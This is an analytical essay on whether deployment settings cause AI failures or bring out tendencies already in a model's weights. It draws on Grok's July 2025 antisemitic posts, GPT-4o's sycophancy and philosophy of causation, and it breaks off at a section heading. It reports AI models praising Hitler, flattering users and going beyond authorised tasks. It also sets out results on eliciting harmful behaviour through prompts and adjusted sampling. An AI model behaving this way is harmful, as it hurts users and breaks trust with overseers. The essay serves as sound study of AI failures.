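# Whether deployment settings cause AI failures or trigger tendencies already in the model

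## What a deployed model consists of, and the two views

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. The episode is now the standard example in arguments about where AI failures come from. In a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces at length, xAI attributed the posts to a software update that had given the model a set of old instructions again. Sceptics replied that a few lines about tone could not produce Nazi rhetoric unless training had already made the model capable of it. The general question is whether deployment settings cause an AI system's failures or only trigger tendencies already in the model.

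### From training to an answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, and repeats the process with that token added. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine the scores. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next token across an enormous body of books, papers and social media posts, and adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce its errors. Only the developer chooses that text, and changing it requires training the model again, which is the slowest and most expensive fix available. Outsiders rarely learn what text was used. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University, pointed out in an interview for Engadget's *How exactly did Grok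 go full 'MechaHitler?'* that this is true even of Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download.

A pretrained model imitates its sources, including the worst of them. In post-training, the developer adjusts the same weights to make the model behave like an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that engineers first fine-tune the model on examples of ideal answers. They then run reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and the weights shift towards the answers that rated highly. OpenAI made five major updates of this kind in about a year to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It publishes the aim of the process in its Model Spec, a document on how its models ought to behave, but does not publish the training recipe. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training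 can miss this aim. A model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently in a situation that training did not cover.

A model's weights stop changing when training ends, and every customer of that version gets the same weights. The deployment configuration is everything an operator sets around them. The best-known part is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. Several parties may write it. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which the model's developer sets rules that the other parties can't override, the firm building an application adds its own, and users add lasting preferences, often without seeing what the others wrote. An operator can edit a prompt in minutes. When GPT-4o began flattering users excessively in April 2025, OpenAI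 changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the flattery. Restoring the previous weights took about 24 hours from the Monday, even though the old version was already available.

Only some companies publish their system prompts, and those that do publish only part of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) covers eight developers and credits two, Anthropic and xAI, with publishing prompts for their frontier systems. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the company publishes one version of its core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and does not publish other versions. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) paired five published Claude prompts with leaked texts for the same models. The published prompts averaged about 3,100 words and the leaked ones about 20,200, and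 most of the extra text concerned tools. Nobody has verified the leaks, though in four of the five pairs the leaked text contains most of the published wording. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison noted that a line xAI blamed for the July posts, the incident in dispute, appears nowhere in the history of the company's published prompts.

The model's input also includes whatever the product fetches, such as web pages, documents, notes from earlier chats or, in Grok's case, the posts above the one it is answering. The operator chooses the sources, but strangers write much of the material, and it changes with every request. Users can often see the sources but not which passages reached the model.

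Tools and permissions determine what a model's output can do. An application developer may let the model search the web, run code or edit files, sometimes only after the user consents, and can change these permissions in an ordinary software release. Outsiders can observe some of the tools in use, but the parts companies omit from their published prompts are mostly the detailed instructions for tools. The program that feeds the model its input and carries out its actions, called a harness, can matter as much as the model's quality. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another that preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The operator also chooses the sampling settings, which control how the program draws each token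 from the model's probabilities, and often an effort level, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers. Changes to these settings take effect at once, and users of a finished product may never learn their values.

The last component is the filters, separate programs that check a request before the model answers or check the answer before anyone reads it. The operator sets them and can adjust them without changing the weights. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and has lifted some of the safeguards on Mythos 5 for a small group of security specialists. When a safeguard on Fable 5 is triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so a tester who triggers one is studying Opus 4.8's weights rather than Fable 5's.

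All these parts shape the same text, and an observer can't tell from the text alone which part is responsible for what. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026), a single-author preprint from a consultancy, gives a short proof. For a given input, let P(w) be the probability that the weights give to the next token w, and Q(w) the probability with which the service actually produces it. Probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the scores, so an operator who adds log(Q(w)/P(w)) to each token's score turns P(w) into P(w) × Q(w)/P(w), which is Q(w), provided that P(w) is above zero wherever Q(w) is. A chatbot that leans towards one political party could therefore have neutral weights and a hidden adjustment, or slanted weights and no adjustment, and give the same answers either way. The result applies only to observers who have nothing but outputs, and an investigator who can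 keep the weights fixed while changing the prompt is in a much better position.

### The terms of the dispute

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. Sugar, for example, is soluble even when it is dry. A model has a disposition if its fixed weights make a certain kind of output likely when it receives a certain kind of input. A disposition is latent if it does not show under ordinary settings. A trigger is an event that brings out a disposition, as adding water does with sugar. The trigger explains why the behavior occurred when it did, but not why the disposition exists. The proximate cause of a failure is the last change before it without which the failure would not have happened when it did.

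A single edit to a system prompt can be both a trigger and a proximate cause, which is part of why the two camps so often misunderstand each other. A disposition also needs a threshold, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so any weights can in principle produce any text. Saying that a model "had it in it" is therefore uninformative unless one also says how likely the behaviour was and over what range of settings.

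### The configuration view and the trigger view

The configuration view holds that the setting is the immediate, fixable cause of the failure. Its best argument comes from cases where the weights stayed the same, but the failure began when someone changed a setting and ended when someone changed it back.

xAI told a story of this shape about Grok, but a cleaner instance comes from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which deals with complaints in spring 2026 that the company's coding assistant had got worse. Anthropic found three changes in the product. On 4 March it had lowered the default level of effort. On 26 March it had shipped a bug that, once a session had sat idle for an hour, deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn. On 16 April it had added a line to the system prompt that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and final answers,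 in most cases, at 100. Anthropic had reversed all three by 20 April. Its engineers also removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, a procedure known as ablation, and on one evaluation the word limits turned out to cost 3% for both of the models they tested. Throughout, the company reports, customers who reached the same models through its programming interface, without Claude Code around them, were unaffected. Willison (2026) accepted that the models themselves were not to blame.

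The company is describing its own mistakes, but the unaffected interface provides a comparison that a simple before-and-after account lacks. The case also fits the configuration view unusually well, because any model would lose track of its work if its notes kept disappearing. The forgetfulness can be explained without a special tendency in the weights, but praise for Hitler is harder to explain that way.

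Defenders of the trigger view hold that configuration only brings out dispositions already in the weights. They point out that the prompt lines xAI blamed asked for bluntness, attention to the tone of a post, and engaging, human replies, but did not mention Jews or Hitler. Something else connected bluntness with Nazi slogans, and training is the obvious candidate. Messing argued that a model may reproduce such material if its pretraining data contained it, and that a change in training was a more likely explanation than a system prompt. If one prompt line was all that had kept the rhetoric back, he said, that would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape." He was speaking before xAI published its fuller explanation, about a different line that the company had just deleted, and he granted that it was hard to be sure without the training data.

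One reply to the argument from content is that the retrieved text is also part of the configuration. xAI maintained that Grok had echoed extremist posts in the threads it was answering, which would mean the slogans were in the input. This does not explain every case, because Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting from users.

Another argument for the trigger view is that deleting a line from a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so another operator's prompt or a user's clever request may bring out the same behaviour again. But some input will draw almost any behaviour out of almost any model, so this argument matters only if people are likely to use such a prompt or request.

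Both views predict that the failure will stop when the setting is changed back, since a tendency also stops showing when its trigger is removed. Reversal therefore cannot settle the matter. The views differ in what they predict for cases outside the incident. If the setting was responsible, other models should fail under the same bad instructions, and this model should behave well under most others. If the weights were responsible, other models should handle the same instructions without failing, while this one should fail under many that look innocent. The results may also be mixed, with a setting that is harmless for one model causing serious failures in another. In that case the setting and the weights interact, so their contributions cannot simply be added up.

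### Four questions in one

People who ask what caused a failure may be asking any of four questions, and the answers can differ for the same incident.

They may be asking what made the difference just before one particular failure. Engineers can often find the answer in a log of changes, but it is not always a setting. For GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI pointed to the training update itself, which, among other changes, had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

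The best place to fix a fault and prevent a repeat need not be the place where it arose. OpenAI used a system prompt to contain a fault that came from training, and its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists changes to both training techniques and system prompts among its longer-term remedies. When users found that Grok 4 was looking up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions, xAI changed the prompt and added, as The Decoder (2025) reported, that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works." xAI would have had no reason to promise the second fix if it had thought the prompt was the whole problem.

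A firm about to build on the same model is more concerned with what predicts failures elsewhere. Knowing that xAI deleted a line from its own prompt is of little use to a firm whose prompt never had that line. The wording of the firm's own prompt is also a weak guide. Neumann and her co-authors reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about whether such instructions produce stable behaviour at all. The firm needs the model's record across many settings, and these records can differ widely between models. OpenAI reports results from a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. These are the developer's own figures for one test, but a gap of that size would be hard to explain if only the setting mattered.

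Finally, where the fault lies matters less for deciding who is responsible than the dispute suggests. xAI trained Grok's weights and wrote its instructions, and Musk had announced the company's merger with X that March, so tracing the posts to a prompt instead of the weights moved the blame from one part of his business to another. The distinction does matter when different firms control the weights and the prompt, as when a bank writes a system prompt for a model it licenses. If an ordinary instruction from the bank triggers behaviour that only the developer could have found in testing, the bank has a fair complaint against the developer, even though the bank made the last change before the failure.

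## What it means to say that a prompt causes or triggers a failure

Philosophers have long argued about cases like the bank's, in which a small event sets off something that had to be ready beforehand. Their distinctions help clarify what someone means by "the prompt caused it" or "the prompt only triggered it", and which measurements would bear on either claim, though they can't explain why a particular chatbot failed.

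### Triggering causes and structuring causes

The contrast behind the trigger view comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske's book *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates it with the thermostat in his house, which turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop is the triggering cause. It explains why the heater came on when it did, but not why the thermostat turned on the heater rather than the washing machine. The structuring cause, which explains that, is the work of the person who wired the thermostat. Dretske also used the term for the wiring itself, the standing condition which that work produced. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), he gives an example from computing, in which moving a mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are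 the structuring causes.

A provocative line in a system prompt seems to fit this scheme. The line corresponds to the drop in temperature, the weights to the wiring, and training to the electrician. The line explains why the model failed this week, and training explains why the line led to slurs rather than jokes.

However, the same thing can be a triggering cause in one comparison and a structuring cause in another. As Ludwig notes, something is a structuring cause only relative to a kind of effect and a background condition, and it is itself the triggering cause of that background condition. A system prompt stays in place for thousands of conversations. Within any one of them, the user's message triggers the reply, and the system prompt is a structuring cause relative to that message. It helps explain why a question about a politician gets a summary in one product and a sneering reply in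 another, so an operator who wrote a prompt that led to sneering can't dismiss it as a mere trigger.

Ludwig rejects Dretske's use of the distinction to explain human action. On Dretske's account, explaining what people do by their reasons means citing facts about how they learned to do it. Ludwig objects that we could explain the actions of someone who had existed for only five minutes. Similarly, two identical sets of weights would respond identically even if different training had produced them, so the claim that the weights contain a tendency is separate from the claim that particular training data put it there. A critic who infers from a bad reply that the training data was bad needs evidence for both claims.

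Ludwig also objects that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. Someone who believes he has been insulted may ignore the insult, return it or plot revenge, depending on what else he believes and wants. The effects of a model's tendencies can vary just as much. A model that matches the tone of the thread it is answering will produce a sonnet in one thread and abuse in another. Training may have caused the model to match tone without giving it a specific tendency towards abuse.

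### One necessary part of a sufficient set

J. L. Mackie's analysis of causes treats the prompt and the weights more evenly. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie 1965) gives the example of experts who trace a house fire to a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no well-placed sprinkler. But these three conditions were sufficient together, and the other two would not have been sufficient without the short-circuit. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is unnecessary but sufficient for the result. In symbols, A is an INUS condition of P if, for some X and some Y, "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient by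 itself.

If A is the provocative line, X includes the weights, the absence of a filter that would have stopped the reply, and perhaps a hostile thread in the input. Y covers every other route to the same failure, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that a user writes to get around a model's safety training). But A could equally be the weights, with the line as part of X. Both are INUS conditions, so Mackie's definition favours neither view. The definition is harder to apply when the model draws tokens at random, because the same weights and prompt may produce a failure in one run and not in the next. One can either count the random draws as part of X or let P be a failure rate above some level instead of a single failure.

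Mackie's analysis is more helpful for checking a company's explanation of a failure. He argued that someone who says "A caused P" often implies that the other conditions A needed to produce P were present, and that nothing else that would have been enough to produce P was. A company that blames a line in its prompt is therefore implying that the failed conversations would have gone well without it. Logs of similar failures from the week before the company added the line would be strong evidence against that, even if the line did make things worse.

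Mackie also pointed out that a question such as "What causes influenza?" is incomplete. It may be about human beings in general, or about why some people fall ill and others don't when all of them have been exposed to the virus. The virus can't be the answer to the second question, because it doesn't vary among the people being compared. Mackie called the range of cases under comparison the causal field. An engineer investigating an incident usually compares one model before and after a prompt edit, so the weights don't vary. A critic compares several models that received similar instructions, which keeps the prompt roughly constant. Much of the disagreement between the two views is about which comparison matters, and each side can be right about the comparison it makes.

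### Interventions, and why people name one cause

*Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a family of theories that treat causes as handles for changing their effects. One of these is James Woodward's interventionist account, from *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, it holds that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability. A barometer's reading correlates with storms, but moving the needle by hand does not cause one. The intervention must also be "surgical", meaning that it changes Y only through X. A drug trial, for example, can mislead if patients recover because someone gave them a pill and not because of what was in it.

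Prompts are easy to test by this standard. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) varied only the prompt, keeping the model, input, decoding procedure and output format fixed, in tests of three open models with between 1.7 and 7 billion weights. In one task, a model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, under a neutral prompt and under prompts that stressed each possibility. In another, it checked claims against evidence. Changing the prompt changed both the models' judgments and the evidence they used. On Woodward's account, that makes the prompt a cause in the full sense, even if we say it "only triggered" the result. A company's emergency rollback is usually a much less precise intervention, because one release may bundle several changes and the users baiting the bot may stop at about the same time.

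By the same standard, the weights are a cause if replacing one model with another changes the failure rate under the same prompt. But replacing the model changes the pretraining text, the post-training and often the size at once, so it can show that the weights matter without showing what in the training was responsible.

In *Causation in Biology* (2010), Woodward added that causal relationships differ in stability, meaning how widely they hold when the background changes. The effect of a line in a prompt is stable if it produces abuse in every model, and less stable if it does so in only one model out of ten, because it then depends on something particular to that model. Such dependence is a matter of degree, and it is close to what defenders of the trigger view have in mind.

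Even when the prompt and the weights are both causes of a failure, people argue about which one is *the* cause. Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe, in *Cause and Norm* (2009), argued that people pick out whichever factor departs from the normal, where "normal" covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen. A fire needs both oxygen and a match, but people blame the match. In one of their examples, a machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it. When both do, people say the red wire caused the short circuit. Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is useful because the abnormal factor is often the best one to change.

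Engineers who have run the same weights for months will see last night's prompt edit as the abnormal factor, while someone who has used a dozen chatbots that can be blunt without praising Hitler will see the model as abnormal. Neither is wrong about the mechanism. They disagree about what is normal, which partly reflects what each expects the company to fix.

### Dispositions, masks and finks

Defenders of the trigger view usually speak of dispositions. The simplest account of dispositions is the conditional analysis, on which an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. For a model, "would do M" means that the probability of M passes the chosen threshold.

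C. B. Martin showed in *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994) that this can't be quite right. He imagined a device, the electro-fink, that detects when something touches a wire and instantly changes whether the wire is live. Suppose the wire is live, and the device cuts the current at the moment of contact. Before anything touches the wire, it is disposed to pass current to whatever touches it, yet no current would pass if something touched it. A fink removes or creates a disposition just when the disposition's trigger arrives, while a mask leaves the disposition in place and blocks its effect. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it would survive a fall, and a poison is still poisonous when taken with an antidote.

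Deployed AI systems contain both masks and finks. A filter that blocks a reply after the model has written it is a mask. So is a line in the system prompt that steers the model away from a subject, because the weights are unchanged and the model would respond as before without it. The safeguard on Fable 5 works more like a fink, because it sends the request that would have tested Fable 5's weights to an older model. A tester who concludes from the older model's clean answer that Fable 5 lacks the tendency is relying on the conditional analysis in a case where it fails.

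Safety training is harder to classify because it changes the model's weights. It may have removed a tendency to insult people, or it may have added a tendency to refuse that keeps the old one from showing. Philosophers disagree about whether something inside an object can interfere with the object's own dispositions. Randolph Clarke argued in *Intrinsic Finks* (2008) that it can, while Sungho Choi has argued that it can't. If Choi is right, a model whose own weights reliably stop it from insulting people when provoked is not disposed to insult them. If Clarke is right, the model may still have that disposition, much as a person with excellent self-control can still be hot-tempered.

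Whether training has removed a tendency or only masked it depends partly on the conditions used to define the tendency. Training may remove a model's tendency to insult people on a plain request but leave its tendency to insult them while playing a villain. These are two dispositions, so "masked" describes the result loosely. This doesn't explain why the second one survived. A few lines of prompt can't teach a model a whole repertoire of slogans, so if they bring out fluent propaganda that was nowhere in the input, the weights must have held the material. But a model can hold that material without tending to produce it. A model that screens posts for hate speech, for example, has to recognise the slogans, and its developer would not want to delete that knowledge. Better evidence of a masked tendency would be that many small, innocent-looking changes to the prompt brought the behaviour back.

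### Why shares of the blame may not exist

If both factors are causes, one might hope to say how much each contributed. An invented example shows the difficulty. Two models each receive a plain prompt and a provocative one, many times over, and fail at these rates:

| | Plain prompt | Provocative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | 30% |
| Model B | 0% | 1% |

Model B with the plain prompt never fails, while model A with the provocative prompt fails 30% of the time. Changing the prompt first raises the failure rate from 0% to 1%, and changing the model then raises it to 30%, so the prompt contributes 1 point and the model 29. Changing the model first leaves the rate at 0%, and changing the prompt then adds all 30 points. The prompt's contribution is therefore either 1 point or 30, depending on the order the experimenter chose.

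A common solution is the Shapley value, which averages a factor's contribution over all possible orders of changing the factors. It gives the prompt 15.5 points and the model 14.5. These add up to 30, but neither is the effect of any actual change. From the same baseline, changing the prompt alone adds 1 point, changing the model alone adds none, and the other 29 appear only when both change. A reader who sees only "52% prompt, 48% model" would reasonably expect replacing the model to remove about half the failures, but under the provocative prompt, replacing A with B would remove 29 out of 30.

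The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general argument in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), where he attacked attempts to divide human traits into genetic and environmental shares. He wrote that if two men build a wall by both laying bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Interacting causes are like the second pair, in that there is no fact about how much of the result belongs to each, only about what each does given the other.

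A difference in failure rates can be divided into shares for the prompt and the model when their effects add. Suppose model B failed 1% of the time under the plain prompt and 6% under the provocative one, while model A failed 11% of the time under the plain prompt and 16% under the provocative one. The provocative prompt would add 5 points for either model, and switching from B to A would add 10 points under either prompt. The prompt would therefore account for a third of the 15-point difference between B under the plain prompt and A under the provocative one, whichever factor changed first. But, as Lewontin stressed about his own field, these shares apply only to the cases compared. If a third model replaced A, the prompt's share could be much larger or smaller.

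### A model as a mixture of voices

There is a simple mathematical picture of how a prompt can have a huge effect on one model and almost none on another. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of components, each of which is a probability distribution over texts. The components could correspond to different sources in the training data, some polite and some toxic. One can group them into an ill-behaved voice P₋ and a well-behaved voice P₊ and write the model as

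P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where α is the proportion of the ill-behaved voice before the model has read anything. Once the model has read a prompt, the proportions shift according to Bayes' rule:

odds of P₋ after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt).

The last fraction compares how probable the prompt's text is under each voice. A prompt that the ill-behaved voice would be far more likely to produce makes the model continue in that voice. The prompt doesn't change the weights, and both terms on the right come from them.

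Suppose the ill-behaved voice starts with a probability of one in ten thousand, or odds of 1 to 9,999. Someone then adds four lines to the prompt, each of which multiplies the odds by ten. The probability rises to about 0.1% after the first line, 1% after the second, 9% after the third and 50% after the fourth. The four lines contribute equally, and deleting any one of them would bring the probability back to 9%. But an engineer watching the failure rate as the lines were added would see almost nothing until the third and a large jump at the fourth, and would probably blame the fourth.

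The same arithmetic applies to the invented example if we assume for simplicity that the ill-behaved voice always fails and the other never does. If the provocative prompt multiplies the odds of failure by 10,000 in both models, then model A must have started at odds of about 1 to 23,000 and model B at about 1 to 990,000. Both would show a failure rate of 0% in a test of a few hundred runs. On the odds scale, the prompt has the same effect on both models, and the models differ by a constant factor of about 42. The interaction of 29 points exists only on the percentage scale. This doesn't restore the shares of blame, because the harm to people depends on how many failures occur, not on how much the odds were multiplied. But a dramatic difference under one prompt may reflect an existing difference that was too small for the test to detect. The equal factor of 10,000 is also an assumption, since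 the same prompt may multiply the odds by a quite different factor in a model with other weights.

Wolf and colleagues use this picture to prove that prompting can defeat any safety training that reduces a behaviour without eliminating it. Their main theorem assumes that every sentence has a true score for the behaviour, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and that the model really is a mixture with α above zero. The ill-behaved voice must have an average score of at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. The two voices must also stay distinguishable: on text drawn from the ill-behaved voice, each further sentence must favour that voice over the other by more than β on average, measured in natural logarithms. However long the prompt grows, this advantage may not fade. Then for any small ε above zero there is a prompt that brings the average score of the model's next sentence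 below γ + ε, and its length in sentences need be no more than

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

If α is one in ten thousand, ε is 0.1 and the shift per sentence is tenfold, this comes to 5.6, so six sentences are enough. The required length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so if training makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer and the shift per sentence stays the same, an attacker needs three more sentences.

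Under some further assumptions, a companion theorem shows that the prompt needed to overcome a protective system prompt grows roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length, so a protective prompt delays the failure but does not rule it out. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from Meta, to be disagreeable, then fed sentences from the copy to the original. Their estimates implied that about three sentences should be enough to make the original disagreeable, and the observed length was similar. A default protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. These results test the theory only indirectly, because the fine-tuned copy stood in for the model's ill-behaved component, which nobody can extract from a real model.

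The same experiments offer evidence on whether safety training removes bad behaviour or masks it. On a logarithmic scale, the estimated shift per sentence was five times as large for the safety-trained model as for a pretrained model without safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and therefore easier to elicit. Suppose training lowered the odds of bad behaviour from 1:99 to 1:999,999, but raised the effect of each line of a prompt from tenfold to a hundredfold. The behaviour would become ten thousand times rarer in ordinary use, but a hostile user would need only three lines instead of two to reach roughly even odds.

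The proof gives the trigger view only limited support, because the prompts it constructs consist of sentences from the ill-behaved voice. A model that is given several paragraphs of abuse and adds another has a tendency to continue in the same way, but the abuse was already in the input. The theorem doesn't show that an instruction to be blunt, with no abuse in it, would have the same effect.

### How much prompting a disposition needs

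If a behaviour counts as latent whenever some prompt could draw it out, every model has a latent disposition to do almost everything. The trigger view is then true of every failure, so it can't explain why any particular one happened. Wolf and colleagues make stricter assumptions, which require a voice that is consistently bad and stays distinct, but no one can check these assumptions directly for a commercial model.

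Dispositions are better treated as a matter of degree, according to how much prompting each one needs. We learn something important about the weights when one ordinary business instruction brings out a failure, but little when the failure appears only after a page of text written to produce it. In the mixture picture, the natural measure is the factor by which a prompt must multiply the odds. Outside that picture, one can measure how many ordinary attempts it takes for the behaviour to appear, or how probable an elicited reply would have been without the eliciting prompt.

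*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) measured both for four small open models: Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B. An auditor, itself a language model, invented 100 scenarios for each of eight behaviours, played the user for three turns, and scored how strongly the tested model's replies showed the behaviour. The main technique changes how the tested model's output is sampled. At each step, the program uses the same weights to compute two probabilities for every possible next token w. The ordinary probability is p(w), and q(w) is the probability when a system prompt and an opening phrase push the model towards the behaviour. The program then samples in proportion to p(w) × q(w)ᵏ, where k sets the strength of the push, and excludes tokens for which p(w) is very low. Afterwards, one can check how probable the chosen tokens were under p alone, in the same conversation without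 the push.

When Qwen3.5-4B was tested for encouraging self-harm, the best of several ordinary samples scored 51% on average. Adjusted sampling raised the average to 99.5%, and adapting the auditor's messages as well raised it to 100%. The elicited replies were not unusual for the unmodified model. Their typical token probability (the geometric mean) was 37.1% with adjusted sampling and 40% with both methods, compared with 27.5% for ordinary replies. The methods were less effective on Gemma-4-E4B, and none raised its average score for encouraging self-harm above 50%. Across the behaviours that Skapars and Manino used to compare methods, the gains on Gemma mostly came with a loss of up to three points in token probability, while the gains on Qwen came with no loss.

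These probabilities are per token, so they are not failure rates. A 100-token reply whose tokens each have a typical probability of 40% has a probability of about one in 10⁴⁰, and any particular long reply is similarly improbable. The risk to a user depends on the total probability of all harmful replies. Skapars and Manino came closer to measuring this by counting how many ordinary replies they had to sample before the highest-scoring one matched the score of one adjusted reply. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, the count ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5. It was highest for Qwen's encouragement of self-harm, even though the elicited tokens were so probable. For political bias, the count was 63 for Qwen and 491 for Gemma, although the two models had nearly the same average score under ordinary sampling, 28% and 27%.

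So models that look alike in a standard test can differ nearly eightfold in how many attempts it takes to produce a failure. The reverse also happened on three behaviours, where Qwen looked more than 30 points safer than Llama under ordinary sampling but equally unsafe under the stronger search. The search also found some transcripts with the maximum score for every model and every behaviour, including a harmless control in which the model brings up goblins for no reason. By the loosest standard, then, all four models have all eight tendencies, as the objection predicted, and differ only in degree. The models are small and another language model did the scoring, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial systems.

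### Four tests for the evidence

The most direct way to tell whether a prompt caused a failure or triggered an existing tendency is to swap the model while keeping the prompt and the rest of the configuration fixed. Even if every model fails, the setting may not be the whole explanation, because different companies train on much of the same web text and may have given their models the same weakness. The experimenter should also report how each model behaves under a plain prompt. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether a model that fails under a provocative prompt reacts badly to provocation or fails all the time.

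Another test is to keep the same model and change the prompt. Deleting the suspect line shows whether it mattered in that context, though in the four-line example, whichever line the investigator deleted would look like the cause. Paraphrasing the line shows whether the model was reacting to its meaning or its wording. If the failure survives ten rewordings, the model is responding to the meaning, and any operator who wants the same thing is at risk. Few other operators will run into a failure that depends on one odd phrase.

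It also matters where the content of the failure came from. Woodward's *Causation in Biology* uses the example of a radio. The on/off switch and the tuning dial both affect what comes out, but only the dial determines which programme plays. If changing the names and claims in the prompt changes the names and claims in the reply, the prompt is working as a dial and has supplied the content. If a line about tone produces detailed propaganda, the line is working more like a switch, and the details came from somewhere else. Investigators have to check the retrieved text before they attribute those details to the weights, as the dispute over Grok's threads showed. Even when a model only copies text it was given, the copying reveals something about the model, since another might have declined.

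The last test is whether the same model fails in the same way under other settings, especially ordinary ones not designed to provoke the failure. Finding out takes many runs. If a model fails in none of 100 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to one in ten thousand, a tester would need about 30,000 runs without a failure, and a popular chatbot has that many conversations very quickly.

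## Company accounts of deployed failures: Grok, Gemini and GPT-4o

Companies rarely publish tests like these after a failure. They usually issue a statement within days, describing logs and weights that outsiders can't examine. Readers can check the statement against the timing of events, the company's other statements and the little data that outsiders have collected. Of the three cases here, Grok's posts of July 2025 have the most evidence available for checking, because the episode took place in public.

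### Sixteen hours in July 2025

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over the weekend, the company edited Grok's published system prompt. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, quotes two of the new instructions, which told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided the claims were well substantiated. Users soon complained that Grok had tilted to the right. On the morning of 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and had cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

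xAI dates the real failure to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. An update to "an upstream code path", software that runs before the model does, gave Grok a set of old instructions on top of its current ones. Polish users noticed first, since it was already morning in Poland. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a video reconstruction by a non-profit organisation, contrasts a neutral reply about politics from 7 July with an obscene one about a Polish politician the next day. At about 8 a.m. Pacific, a troll account with an invented Jewish-sounding name celebrated the deaths of children in the Texas floods. When users brought Grok into the thread, it remarked on the surname with an antisemitic catchphrase. One user asked which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, and Grok named Hitler. Others got it to write violent sexual fantasies about a named man. In one hour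 it repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times, according to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which members of both houses of Congress signed. xAI disabled Grok's text replies at 3:13 p.m., a little over 16 hours after the update.

xAI's explanation developed over four days. On the evening of 8 July, the company announced through Grok's account that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which describes a filter. It also said that users were helping it to see "where training could be improved". The next day Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". PC Gamer reported that he later blamed "a system prompt regression". xAI did not describe the faulty update or identify the three lines about bluntness, tone and engaging replies until late on Friday 11 July. These explanations are compatible, since a model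 instructed to match the tone of a thread will be easy to manipulate, but by the end of the week xAI no longer mentioned training.

Some posts on Grok's account read like the bot's own output rather than company statements. At about 6 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July, one blamed "an earlier model iteration", and others claimed that Musk had "dialed down the woke filters". These posts are poor evidence of what caused the failure, because a model can repeat its system prompt, which is in its input, but has no comparable access to its weights or its maker's decisions.

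### The published line and the forgotten instructions

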